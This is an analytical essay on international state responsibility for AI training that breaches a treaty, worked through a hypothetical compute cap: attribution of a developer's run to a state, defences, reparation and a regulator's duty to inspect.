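# What a state owes when a state-directed AI developer breaches an international obligation

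## The rules that apply and the example used here

State responsibility is the branch of international law that governs what happens after a state breaks an international obligation. It applies to treaties and unwritten rules, whatever their subject. Most of these obligations bind states and not companies, so a firm that builds artificial intelligence (AI) models normally cannot break a treaty, because it is not a party to one, though its government may be. If the firm trains a model because a ministry told it to, international law can treat the training as the state's own act, and the state is then responsible for it much as it would be for the conduct of its army. If the firm acts on its own account, the state is not responsible for the firm's conduct. It may still be responsible for the conduct of its own officials, for example if they had a duty to supervise the firm and did nothing.

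International lawyers divide the relevant rules into primary and secondary rules. Primary rules require a state to do something, such as admit inspectors, or to refrain from something, such as placing a weapon in space. Secondary rules apply when a state breaks a primary rule, and they determine whose conduct counts as the state's, when a breach exists, what the state then owes and who may demand it. Contracts work in a similar way. A contract may oblige a supplier to deliver by Friday, but the rules on what a late supplier owes are mostly in the general law, so the parties need not write them out. A new treaty on AI would likewise need its own primary rules, but the existing secondary rules would apply unless its parties agreed on different consequences.

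### Where the secondary rules come from

The *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the ILC Articles, are the standard text of the secondary rules. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly to develop and write down international law, adopted the 59 articles on 3 August 2001, after more than forty years of work on the subject. The yearbook volume for that session (International Law Commission, 2007) contains a commentary on each article and lists the issues members were still debating in the final session: serious breaches of obligations to the international community, countermeasures, the settlement of disputes, and whether the text should become a treaty.

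In December 2001 the UN General Assembly took note of the Articles on State Responsibility and commended them to governments, leaving their future form open. States have not turned them into a convention since, so the Articles as such do not bind any state.

The Articles' authority comes from customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. Courts use the Articles as evidence of what those rules are. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, cited the Articles in its climate change opinion of 23 July 2025 and treated the rules on state responsibility as customary. The United Nations circulated it as *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The opinion discusses consequences in the same order as the Articles: performance, cessation and guarantees of non-repetition,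 then restitution, compensation and satisfaction. The Court applied these rules to greenhouse gases even though nobody designed them for that purpose, which is a fairly good reason to expect that they would apply to AI.

Some of the Articles' provisions on countermeasures are much less settled than the basic rule that a state must repair the injury it causes. The final text also has no part on dispute settlement. The ICJ can decide a case between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, so a state can be legally responsible even if no court can rule on it.

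### When a company's act becomes a state's wrongful act

Under Article 2 of the ILC Articles, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Both elements are required. A government laboratory's training of a very large model is not internationally wrongful if no rule binding the state forbids it. Nor is a state responsible for a private firm's conduct merely because a treaty forbids the state to do the same thing.

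Article 2 requires neither damage nor bad intent, though a particular primary rule may require one or the other. A state can therefore commit a wrongful act that causes no financial loss.

Attribution connects the company's conduct to the state, and four routes in the ILC Articles could plausibly matter for an AI developer. The conduct of a state organ, such as a ministry, a court or a regulator, counts as the state's conduct (Article 4). So does the conduct of a body that is not an organ but which the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, as long as it is acting in that capacity at the time (Article 5). The conduct of a company with no official powers also counts if the company carries it out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8). Finally, a state can make someone else's conduct its own afterwards by acknowledging and adopting it (Article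 11). An AI developer is unlikely to fit the other routes, which cover organs that one state lends to another, people who take over public functions when the authorities have collapsed, and successful rebels.

Under Article 12 of the ILC Articles, a state breaches an international obligation when its conduct does not conform to what the obligation requires, whether the obligation comes from a treaty, custom or another source. The obligation must have bound the state when the act took place (Article 13). A training run that ended before a treaty took effect for the state therefore cannot breach that treaty, however much harm the model causes later. Under Article 3, a run that breaches an international obligation is wrongful under international law even if the state's own statutes permitted or required it.

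A state may also have one of the six excuses that the ILC Articles recognise: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. A valid excuse lasts only as long as the circumstances behind it, and Article 27 does not settle whether the state must still compensate others for their material losses.

### What follows from a wrongful act

The ILC Articles provide for these consequences:

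- Continued performance (Article 29): the state must still keep the obligation it broke.
- Cessation (Article 30): it must end the wrongful act if the act is still going on.
- Non-repetition (Article 30): it must offer assurances and guarantees against a repeat, if the circumstances call for them.
- Reparation (Article 31): it must make good the injury, by restitution, compensation, satisfaction or some combination.
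- Countermeasures (Articles 22 and 49 to 54): another state may, without force and within limits, suspend an obligation it owes to the responsible state in order to make that state comply.

Countermeasures are optional for other states. The rest are duties of the responsible state, and they arise from the wrongful act itself, before anyone has gone to court.

### Binding instruments on AI in December 2026

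A state can breach an obligation only if a primary rule imposes one, and few primary rules have been written for AI. The main one is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of 46 European states separate from the European Union (EU), opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and describes it in an overview as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. It had 21 signatories once Albania signed in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel, but not China.

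Signing the convention does not bind a state to its terms; the state must also ratify it. The convention enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina, so far the only member state to have ratified, followed on 28 October, according to the October list in the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The November list, which runs to the 9th, contains no further ratifications, so three more are needed. Because a three-month waiting period follows the fifth ratification, the convention cannot be in force in December 2026 even if several states ratified in late November. A fifth ratification in December would bring it into force on 1 April 2027.

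The Council of Europe's convention on AI would change little for the training of models if it entered into force. It obliges its parties to adopt measures on matters such as transparency, privacy, accountability, risk assessment and remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. It sets no limit on the size of a training run or on computing power. Its closest provision to a prohibition requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI, rather than its training, need a moratorium or a ban. The convention excludes national defence entirely, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it probably wouldn't apply even to a training run larger than any before it.

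The convention also has few provisions on what one party owes another after a breach. Parties report to a conference of the parties and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The convention has no clause on cessation or reparation between states, so the general secondary rules would have to govern both.

The EU's AI Act is also binding law, but it regulates companies. Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces a declaration in which the EU undertakes to use the Act to apply the convention's principles to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there. This is quite different from a promise among rival states about how much computing power anyone may use.

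Negotiations elsewhere have yet to produce binding rules. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop rules within two years. Around 100 countries had wanted those rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, and the outcome left open whether they would be, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The News International. Three days later, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported a non-binding call by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year.

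The convention does not limit training, and the two UN efforts have not yet produced rules that could. It is hard to rule out a confidential deal between two governments, or a clause on computing power in an agreement on another subject. States also have older obligations that may reach AI. In the climate opinion, for instance, the ICJ applied a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, with due diligence (roughly, the care expected of a state in its position) as the standard. It is uncertain whether a comparable duty covers the harm a trained model does abroad. A treaty with a plain numerical limit makes the problems of responsibility easier to see, so the example here uses one, which for now has to be invented.

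### The hypothetical case

In this hypothetical case, States A, B and C are parties to a treaty that is in force for all of them and caps training runs at 10^27 operations. A training run is the computation in which a developer fits a model to data, and an operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Each party promises not to carry out a run above the cap. Each also promises to take proper steps, including inspection, to keep developers on its territory below the cap.

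Developer D, a private company in State A, trains a model with 4 × 10^27 operations, four times the cap. The model then causes $2 billion of damage in State B. State C suffers no damage.

In version 1, State A's ministry ordered the run. In version 2, the evidence shows only that State A's regulator received warnings about the run and ignored them.

The size of the run makes the warnings more significant. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each completing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach the cap and about fifteen months to reach D's total. A regulator that heard of such a run early would have had months to send an inspector.

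In version 1 the ministry is an organ of State A and D acted on its instructions, so the training run, at four times the legal limit, is State A's act. It breaches the promise not to exceed the cap. In version 2 nothing connects the run to State A in that way, but the regulator is also an organ, so its failure to inspect is an omission of State A. The breach in version 2 is of the promise to take proper steps, and State B would have to show that the regulator's inaction fell short of that promise.

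Version 2 describes what State B can prove, which may be less than what happened. The ministry could have given its order by telephone and kept no record. Governments seldom publish their instructions to AI companies, so a real dispute could easily begin as version 2. It would become version 1 only if a leaked document or an engineer revealed the order.

In version 2, whether State A is in breach depends partly on the treaty's wording. If the treaty provided that no run above the cap may take place on a party's territory at all, State A would be in breach even if its regulator had been careful and D had outwitted it. Lawyers call a promise of that kind an obligation of result, and a promise to make proper efforts an obligation of conduct. One treaty can contain both. In the climate opinion, the ICJ found that parties to the Paris Agreement have an obligation of result to prepare, communicate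 and maintain national climate plans, and obligations of conduct to carry them out. The Court added that the line between the two is not necessarily impermeable. The example uses the milder obligation of conduct because states seem more likely to accept it, since few governments would want to guarantee the behaviour of every company with a data centre.

The example also assumes that State A has no excuse, which seems realistic. In version 1, State A might plead necessity, arguing that a rival was about to overtake it. Under Article 25 of the ILC Articles, that plea works only if the breach was the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It fails if State A contributed to the situation or seriously impaired an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation. Fear of losing a technological race would have trouble meeting any of these conditions.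 In version 2, State A might plead force majeure and call D's run an unforeseen event beyond its control, but the warnings the regulator had received make that difficult.

Finally, the example assumes that the model caused the $2 billion of damage and that State B can prove it. This favors State B, because tracing a loss to one model, and then to the extra computing power used for it, could be the hardest part of a real claim. State C has no loss, but State A made it the same promises it made to State B, and State C's own developers presumably stayed under the cap while D did not.

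## First view: full responsibility follows once the conduct is attributed

Lawyers could take three views of what a state should owe for a training run like D's. The simplest is that the general rules apply unchanged once the ministry's order has made the run State A's own act. Lawyers could instead judge State A by its efforts to prevent the run, or let the treaty set its own consequences. The first view is appealing largely because it needs no new secondary rules.

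Article 1 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the official text of the ILC Articles, makes a state responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. In version 1, State B must show that the ministry ordered the run and that the run exceeded 10^27 operations. It doesn't have to show that the ministry meant harm or was careless, or that anyone suffered a loss.

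This strictness comes from the cap, since some other obligations require intent or damage. The International Law Commission gives the example of genocide, which requires intent because the Genocide Convention defines it that way. But a state that has promised to enact a uniform law breaks its promise by not enacting it, and the other parties need not show any damage. A training cap resembles that promise. In the earlier data centre example, State A would be in breach as soon as the run crossed the cap, about eleven months before D had a finished model that could hurt anyone.

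Two good practical reasons support a strict rule. Other governments may be able to estimate the size of a run from a data centre's chips and electricity use, but they can hardly find out what a minister intended. State A could also have complied simply by not ordering the run, whereas a government that supervises private developers may miss a run despite real effort.

### The treaty and State A's own law

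Once State A is responsible for the breach, it must stop the breach and repair the injury (Article 28), and it must still observe the cap (Article 29). Paying State B $2 billion would not entitle State A to a second run of the same size, and neither would announcing that it no longer accepted the treaty. An injured state may sometimes choose to terminate a treaty over a serious breach, but State A cannot make that choice for State B. A treaty may remain in force even when both sides have breached it. In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the ICJ held that continuing breaches by both parties had not ended their 1977 treaty.

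State A's own laws may make it hard to comply. Its company law presumably treats D as a separate person that owns its model, and its constitution may prevent a ministry from seizing private property without a court order. Under Article 32, these laws do not justify failing to stop the breach or repair the injury. State A might have to change its law. The International Law Commission gives the example of a 1906 dispute between Japan and the United States over discriminatory education policies in California, which ended when California revised its legislation.

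D's separate personality does matter earlier, when a court decides whether the run is State A's act. International law normally treats even a state-owned company as acting for itself. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal declined to attribute to Iran a seizure of property by its national oil company, because there was no proof that the state had used its ownership to direct the seizure. Tribunals have attributed a company's conduct to the state where the state used its ownership or control specifically to achieve a particular result. In version 1, the ministry's order establishes that the run is State A's act, and State A cannot raise D's separate personality again when State B asks for reparation.

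Harsher consequences apply to serious breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules that states cannot set aside even by agreement. Under Article 41, all states must cooperate to end such a breach by lawful means, and none may recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it. These provisions would seldom apply to an AI developer's conduct. The norms that the International Law Commission lists as clearly accepted are the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery, racial discrimination, crimes against humanity and torture, and the right to self-determination. A cap on training would qualify only if the international community of states as a whole recognised it as peremptory. Article 40 also requires the breach to be gross or systematic. A state that had its developer build a system for selecting the victims of a genocide could meet both tests, whatever the size of the model.

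### How scholars of military AI apply the rules

Much of the legal writing on states and AI concerns weapons, where the difficulty is that a machine may have chosen the target. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that attribution requires human conduct, and so looks for the people whose decisions contributed to the violation. If a soldier uses recognition software to see better, the soldier's own conduct is enough for attribution. An air-defence system in automatic mode leaves its operator too little time to intervene, so Boutin looks to the officials who decided to activate it and set its limits. Software that recommends targets falls between these cases. If the operator's approval is only a formality, Boutin would rely on the conduct of the commanders who adopted the system.

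Boutin concludes that military AI leaves no gap in state responsibility, although a future system might act so independently that its link to any human decision became too weak. The state could then perhaps be responsible for the system's conduct under Article 8, with the system treated as the state's agent. Boutin is uneasy about this solution because it would treat software as an agent in its own right.

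Rohit Gupta objects in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) that Boutin relies on causation, which the International Law Commission deliberately left out of the rules on attribution. Gupta also reports Paola Gaeta's view that a state actor's initial decision to deploy a system is enough for attribution, even if the system is fully autonomous. This disagreement matters much less under a training cap than it would under a treaty regulating what models do, because the wrongful conduct is the training run, which people ordered and carried out. State B must still show that the run caused its loss to recover the $2 billion, but that is a question of reparation.

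Boutin's account of the development stage is more useful for a case like D's. A state can incur responsibility before it deploys a system, because developing or buying one is an act of the state when its organs or entities it controls do it. Some obligations apply at that stage. Parties to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for example, must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon they are developing or acquiring. Boutin derives from such obligations a duty of "compliance-by-design", which requires states to build their legal obligations into a system from the start, question suppliers even when they are secretive, test what they buy, and halt or rethink a project that cannot be made lawful.

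This supports the first view only in part. Boutin agrees that a breach can occur during development and without damage, but many of the duties in the article are duties of diligence. If the treaty had only required its parties to develop AI with care, State A could argue that it had been careful. Boutin also says that making states liable for harm from military AI even when they have taken proper care would require new rules. State A's case is different because it broke a cap that it had already accepted.

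### The defences State A might raise

State B has to prove the order and the breach. If State A then relies on an excuse, it must prove that excuse. The International Law Commission points out that often only the state claiming an excuse knows all the relevant facts.

State A might say that State B agreed to the run. Under Article 20, consent excuses conduct only towards the state that gave it, only if it is valid, and only within its limits. An official with the authority to consent must actually have done so before or during the run. State A cannot argue that State B would have agreed if asked. Suppose State B had joined the project and approved a run of 2 × 10^27 operations. That approval would not cover a run twice as large, just as permission for commercial aircraft to cross a country's airspace does not cover aircraft carrying troops. State B's consent also would not excuse State A's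 conduct towards State C, which had not consented.

Force majeure does not excuse State A's breach in version 1, though it sounds like the natural defence when an AI model behaves in a way that nobody could foresee or control. Article 23 requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that made it materially impossible to keep the obligation. State A broke the cap by running the computation, which the ministry had chosen to do. The finished model's behaviour cannot have made it impossible to stay under the cap many months earlier.

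The plea would be more serious under a treaty that prohibited states' AI systems from entering other states' computer networks. State A could then argue that it had not foreseen its model's intrusion. But the plea fails if the event was of an easily foreseeable kind. A government that deploys a model knowing that it sometimes acts unexpectedly would struggle to show that it was not, even if nobody had predicted the particular intrusion.

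Article 23 also rules out force majeure if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or together with other factors, or if the state assumed the risk. The International Law Commission reads both exclusions fairly narrowly. The state must have contributed substantially to the situation, and a state that did so unwittingly and in good faith may still use the defence. A state assumes the risk only if it does so unequivocally and towards the states to which it owes the obligation. Knowing that models are unpredictable is probably not enough, so drafters who want to exclude this defence should state in the treaty that each party bears the risk.

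In the same Verfassungsblog post, Gupta expects states accused of too little diligence to plead force majeure or the "black box" problem, meaning that nobody can fully explain a model's behavior. Gupta thinks such arguments will probably succeed if the state can at least show it had regulation in place. That may be right for a state that failed to control someone else's system, but it is hard to see how these arguments help a state that ordered the breach.

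Distress (Article 24) is narrower still. It applies when the person who acts has no other reasonable way of saving their own life or the lives of people in their care. It fails if the state brought about the situation or if the act is likely to create a comparable or greater danger. The leading case arose after French agents sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in 1985. France agreed with New Zealand to keep two French officers on the Pacific island of Hao for three years, but removed both early. The arbitrators accepted distress for the removal of one officer, who had an urgent medical problem. They rejected it for the other, who was pregnant and wanted to see her dying father, because her life and the child's were never in danger. They also found France in breach for not returning the first officer once the emergency had passed.

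An engineer who kept D's run going because an armed intruder threatened to shoot might qualify. A ministry that wanted a better model for designing medicines would not qualify, however many lives it hoped to save, because the patients were not in the care of the people who ordered the run.

Necessity (Article 25) is harder to dismiss if State A has a better reason than fear of losing a race. Suppose criminals had a model that could disable State A's power grid, and State A trained a larger one to find the weaknesses first. The grid is plausibly an essential interest. State A would need evidence of the danger, since a mere possibility is not enough. But the ICJ accepted in the Danube case that even a distant peril can be "imminent" if it is certain and inevitable, which would help a state whose response took fifteen months.

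The main obstacle is that the run must have been the only way to protect the grid. Lawful alternatives count even if they cost more or are less convenient, and they include cooperation with other states, so State A could have asked the other parties for an exemption or proposed a joint project. In 1967 the British government bombed the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian tanker stranded outside British waters, to burn off oil that threatened the coast. It did so only after other measures had failed, and no state protested. State A would need to show that it, too, had tried other measures and that they had failed.

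Even then, State A would not be the sole judge of whether the run seriously impaired an essential interest of State B, State C or the international community. The plea would also fail if State A had contributed substantially to the danger, as it might have if the criminals had stolen their model from a ministry laboratory. Some obligations exclude necessity by implication, because states meant them to apply in the kind of emergency a government would plead. State B could argue that the cap is one of these. States would presumably adopt a cap because they expected one another to feel compelled to exceed it.

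Self-defence (Article 21) is unlikely to help the state either. It covers lawful measures under the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack, and a rival's training run would hardly count as an armed attack.

If State A had a valid defence, State B might still recover some money, because Article 27 leaves that question open. The International Law Commission explains that without this possibility a state could protect its own interests at an innocent state's expense. In the Danube case, Hungary acknowledged that necessity would not free it from compensating its partner. The Commission left the amount to agreement between the states concerned. State B would have a strong argument for compensation if State A had pleaded necessity, but a weak one if State B had consented to the run. State A would also have to halt the run once the emergency ended, even if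 D was only halfway through.

### Proof and the incentive to keep developers at a distance

The first view depends on proof that State A gave the order, which will often be missing. In 1986 the ICJ considered American support for the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government. It found that heavy subsidies and other help did not make all the contras' acts those of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the alleged violations took place. By that standard, government grants, cheap electricity and a promise to buy the finished model would not make D's run an act of State A.

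In *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, Zigane argues that when an armed group uses AI, it is extremely difficult to prove that a state directed the group's violations, because algorithms are opaque and human control over the weapons is eroding. Zigane therefore prefers the test of overall control, which the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used in the Tadić case in 1999. The test is met if the state has a role in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions.

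I would not expect the looser test to rescue many claims against AI developers.

The Yugoslavia tribunal developed the "overall control" test for armed groups, and the International Law Commission noted that the tribunal's case concerned individual criminal responsibility and humanitarian law. In 2007, the ICJ declined to use the test for state responsibility in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia.

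A better reply is that a training run is easier to trace than a decision on a battlefield. A model's opacity, which may hide why it picked a target, does not hide who ordered fifteen months of computation. A run of that size takes contracts, budgets, chips and staff, and any of these may leave a record. State B also needs to prove only one of the links in Article 8 (instructions, direction or control), so a single order is enough, without proof that the ministry ran D's daily business. Still, most of the records will be in State A. State B will often fail to get them, and the first view does not help it in those cases.

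Critics can also object that strict consequences give State A a reason to distance itself from D, if it owes full reparation for a run it ordered and perhaps nothing for one it merely welcomed. The rules on disobedience strengthen this incentive. Under Article 7, the excess is still the state's act if a government laboratory ignores an instruction to stay under the cap, but if a private company does so while carrying out a lawful order, the excess is generally not the state's act unless the company was under the state's effective control. A ministry could therefore order a run just below the cap and ask few questions, and the state would generally not be responsible if D exceeded the cap.

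Supporters of the first view have a partial answer. A state cannot avoid responsibility for a body that acts as one of its organs by denying it that status in domestic law, and a court may disregard the separate status of a company that exists only for evasion. A government that keeps its distance and cannot give orders also may not get the model it wanted. Reducing what State A owes for a run it ordered would weaken the incentive to keep its distance, but only by reducing what it owes for deliberate breaches. How much State A gains from distance depends mostly on what it would owe for failing to stop D, and it gains very little if that is close to full reparation.

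## Second view: the state should answer for its own failure to prevent

On the second view, State A answers for failing to stop D, even if nobody can prove that the ministry ordered the run. The regulator's inaction is State A's own conduct, so nobody has to decide whether D was acting for the state.

The International Court of Justice reasoned this way about greenhouse gases in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025). Some participants had argued that a private company's emissions are not attributable to any state. The Court answered in paragraph 428 that states must regulate private actors with due diligence, and that a state breaches this duty through its own acts and omissions. The question of attributing the company's conduct therefore does not arise. In D's case, the wrongful act would be the regulator's failure to act on the warnings, rather than the training run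 it failed to prevent.

Under paragraph 409 of the opinion, a state is responsible if it failed to take all the measures within its power to prevent the harm, not merely because the harm occurred. A court has to judge that on the facts of the particular case. Under this view, State A could therefore escape responsibility even if D broke the cap and the model did $2 billion of damage.

The opinion is advisory, so it does not bind states as a judgment would. The Court could also rely on the customary duty to prevent environmental harm. AI has no clear counterpart to that duty, which is the main weakness of the second view, at least until states conclude a treaty like the one in the example.

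### Why State B might prefer this claim

The best argument for the second view is that State B can probably prove its case. A regulator's inaction usually leaves evidence, such as a licence, a staff list with no inspectors on it, or an unanswered letter, whereas a minister's order may leave none. State B can also create part of the evidence itself. If its intelligence service suspects a large run, its embassy can send State A a dated note, and State A will then find it hard to claim that it did not know.

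This claim also reduces what State A gains by keeping D at a distance. A ministry that hints at what it wants and asks no questions may owe nothing under the first view, but under the second its failure to ask is the breach. In paragraph 427 of its climate opinion, the ICJ counted granting fossil fuel exploration licences and subsidies among the ways a state may fail to take appropriate action. By the same reasoning, government support for D that was too weak to make the run State A's own act could still be evidence that State A had failed to prevent it.

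A state that ordered a run also failed to prevent it, so State B can plead both claims from the outset. The order would be its main claim and the failure to prevent its fallback.

If State A did order the run, relying on the fallback alone would understate what it did, because the finding would be only that its regulator was careless. State A might be happy to accept that finding. This matters less if both breaches lead to the same reparation, but they may not, since the ICJ awarded Bosnia no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent genocide.

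### What State B must prove

State B has to show that State A had an obligation to prevent runs above the cap, knew or should have known about the risk, was able to act, and did not take reasonable measures.

The treaty in the example states the obligation, but a real treaty might be less explicit. According to law of the sea tribunals, international lawyers generally read a promise "to ensure" a result as an obligation of due diligence (discussed in Kenny 2023, a critical article on diligence in cyberspace). A drafter who wants State A to guarantee the result should therefore use stronger words than "ensure".

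The main issue in the Corfu Channel case was whether Albania knew about mines in its waters. In October 1946 the mines badly damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The ICJ never established who had laid them, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania knew about them and did not warn the approaching ships. The Court refused to infer this knowledge just from Albania's control of its waters. But it accepted that a state can rarely collect direct evidence on another state's territory, so it allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence that left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had been watching the strait closely, and experts found that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying the mines.

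A large training run also leaves evidence outside the data centre. State A's customs service may have recorded the chips, and its grid operator will have noticed the electricity use. If each of D's 100,000 chips draws a kilowatt, including cooling, the site needs about 100 megawatts day and night. But a data centre that serves finished models to customers also uses a great deal of power, so this evidence shows that D could have carried out the run more clearly than it shows that D was doing so. The warnings in version 2 matter so much for this reason.

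The Albanian authorities had actual knowledge. State A may not have had it, for example if the warnings reached a junior official who filed them unread. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, decided in 2007, the ICJ held that the duty to prevent arises when a state learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it. Lawyers call the second constructive knowledge. A government with a duty to inspect could hardly defend itself by saying that it never inspected. Mario Oyarzábal, a member of the International Law Commission, wants the Commission to examine this standard more closely. He points out in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (2026) that better technology raises the level of what a state ought to know, so State A's duty would depend on what a regulator using current technology should have noticed.

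Iran's ability to act was easy to establish after militants occupied the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, because the authorities had ended an earlier attack on the same embassy that February. In its 1980 judgment, the ICJ did not treat the initial November attack as Iran's own act, but it still held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy from it. Treaties required Iran to provide that protection, and the authorities knew from the embassy's calls for help that they had to act. They had the means to do so but did nothing.

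The Court treated the militants' continuing detention of the hostages as an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed the occupation and the authorities had decided to continue it. Similarly, if State A's government learned of D's run, praised it and announced that the nation would keep the model, State B could argue that State A had adopted the run as its own, even though State A's original breach was only an omission.

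Serbia's position was less obvious, since the killings at Srebrenica took place in another country. The ICJ assessed Serbia's capacity to influence the Bosnian Serb forces and gave great weight to the close political, military and financial links between them. It also ruled out the defence that nothing Serbia did would have been enough. A state must still use the means it has, partly because its efforts combined with those of other states might succeed. State A therefore could not excuse its inaction by saying that D would have moved the run to another country.

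A state with few engineers and little money has a better argument that it was unable to prevent the breach. Oyarzábal would take each state's capacities into account, without making the standard depend entirely on them, and would also ask whether other states could help. A small country that hosts a foreign company's data centre might not be able to audit a training run, but it could ask another party to the treaty to send people who can. A lack of legal powers is a weaker excuse. If State A's regulator had no right to enter D's premises, State A should have given it one, since paragraph 428 treats missing legislation as a possible failure of diligence.

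The remaining question is whether the measures were reasonable. In Pulp Mills (2010), Argentina complained about two mills that Uruguay had authorised on their shared river. The ICJ held that a state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and monitor public and private operators. It found that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform and negotiate before authorising the mills, but that Argentina had not proved a breach of the duty to prevent pollution.

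State B could easily end up with a similar result. If the treaty required State A to report planned runs above some size and State A reported nothing, State B would have a simple claim for failure to report. A claim that State A supervised the developer poorly would need much more evidence.

It is also unclear how demanding the standard is. In the genocide case, the ICJ asked whether Serbia had "manifestly" failed to take the measures within its power. Paragraph 409 of the climate opinion does not use that word, and the Court described the standard for climate change as stringent. It would be risky to infer much from one missing word. Penelope Ridings is the International Law Commission's Special Rapporteur on due diligence, the member who prepares its reports on the subject. In *Due Diligence in International Law* (2025), a talk to the Council of Europe's legal advisers, Ridings observes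 that the courts have not explained what a stringent standard requires that a lower one does not.

### What State A's regulator should have done

The leading cases on diligence concern mines, an embassy, pulp mills and a genocide, so applying them to AI training takes some guesswork. The International Court of Justice's climate opinion provides a reasonable list of considerations: appropriate measures, scientific and technological information, international rules and standards, the state's capabilities, precaution, risk assessment, and notification and consultation. A court applies these objectively, so State A's belief that it did enough would not settle the matter.

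State A could start by requiring a licence for any run above 10^26 operations, a tenth of the cap. D's data centre completes 10^20 operations a second, so it would reach that threshold in about twelve days. An unlicensed run would then be illegal under State A's own law more than three months before it broke the treaty, giving the regulator a reason to intervene early. The application should state the number of chips, the planned number of operations and the site, so that an inspector can check them. But a licence can also make State A's position worse. If the regulator approved a run of 4 × 10^27 operations, State B could complain about the approval itself, a far stronger claim than one about missed warnings.

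How often should inspectors visit? The interval between visits, plus the time it takes to halt a run, should be shorter than the time a site needs to reach the cap:

interval + time to halt < cap ÷ operations per second

D's site reaches the cap in about 116 days. If D started its run the day after an annual inspection, it could complete roughly 3.2 × 10^27 operations before the next one, more than three times the cap. With visits every 91 days, the inspector would find the run at about 79 percent of the cap, and the government would have about 25 days to stop it before it reached the cap. But a site with 400,000 of the same chips reaches the cap in 29 days, so quarterly visits would be almost useless. A regulator that applied one timetable to every data centre could have trouble showing that it had taken account of technological information.

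Visits alone are probably not enough for the largest sites. Continuous records of chip use would help, and so would requiring the electricity company to report unusual demand. State A should be free to choose the combination, because an obligation of conduct normally gives a state some choice of means. State B should have to show that the combination was inadequate, not merely that another would have worked better.

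Version 2 is strongest for State B on the regulator's response to warnings. If the first credible warning arrived on day 30 of the run, the regulator had about 86 days before D reached the cap. It could have demanded D's records, visited the site, ordered a halt and, if D refused, had the power cut off, but it did none of these. If the first warning arrived on day 200, D had already broken the cap, so State A could not have prevented the excess. But the run still had nearly nine months to go, and State A could have limited the excess and told State B about the danger. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm similarly require a state to take appropriate measures to prevent significant harm or at least to minimise the risk of it.

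These are easy cases because the regulator did nothing. Suppose instead that it wrote to D, and D replied that the run would stop at 8 × 10^26 operations. Accepting that answer without looking at any records would probably not be enough, since checking it against the number of chips and the length of the run would take an afternoon. If the inspectors did visit and D showed them convincing but falsified records, State A would have a good defence, because fraud by a private company can defeat a careful regulator and paragraph 409 does not require a state to guarantee the result. There is a good deal of room for argument between these cases. A government that wants to avoid responsibility without much inconvenience to its developers might produce a lot of paperwork but carry out few inspections, and a court would have to consider more than the paperwork.

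D might also split a run between data centres in State A and another party, so that each government sees only a run below the cap. The ICJ held that the law of state responsibility can address cases in which several states contribute to the same damage, and that a claimant may proceed against one without the others. Each government would answer for its own failure. But if neither knew about the other half of the run, perhaps neither failed, unless the treaty required them to compare records.

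### Whether states already have a duty to prevent AI disasters

The cap and the promise to inspect are invented, so supporters of the second view who want to apply it before states adopt a treaty need another source for the duty. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction.

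Their argument begins with the size of the possible harm. Most of the experts who warn about extinction do not say that it is likely, and scientists do not agree on its probability. Druzin and colleagues think the precautionary principle exists for exactly this situation. On their account, when delay could lead to irreversible harm, states should not postpone preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain. They regard this as a general principle of international law that has grown beyond its environmental origins. They also rely on the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. Read together with the precautionary principle, they argue, this right obliges states to regulate AI developers before anyone can prove that the threat is real.

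The climate opinion lends this argument some support. The ICJ held that human rights law requires states to take necessary measures to protect the climate, which may include regulating private actors. If governments must regulate oil companies to protect human life, it is hard to see why a company's AI models should be exempt in principle.

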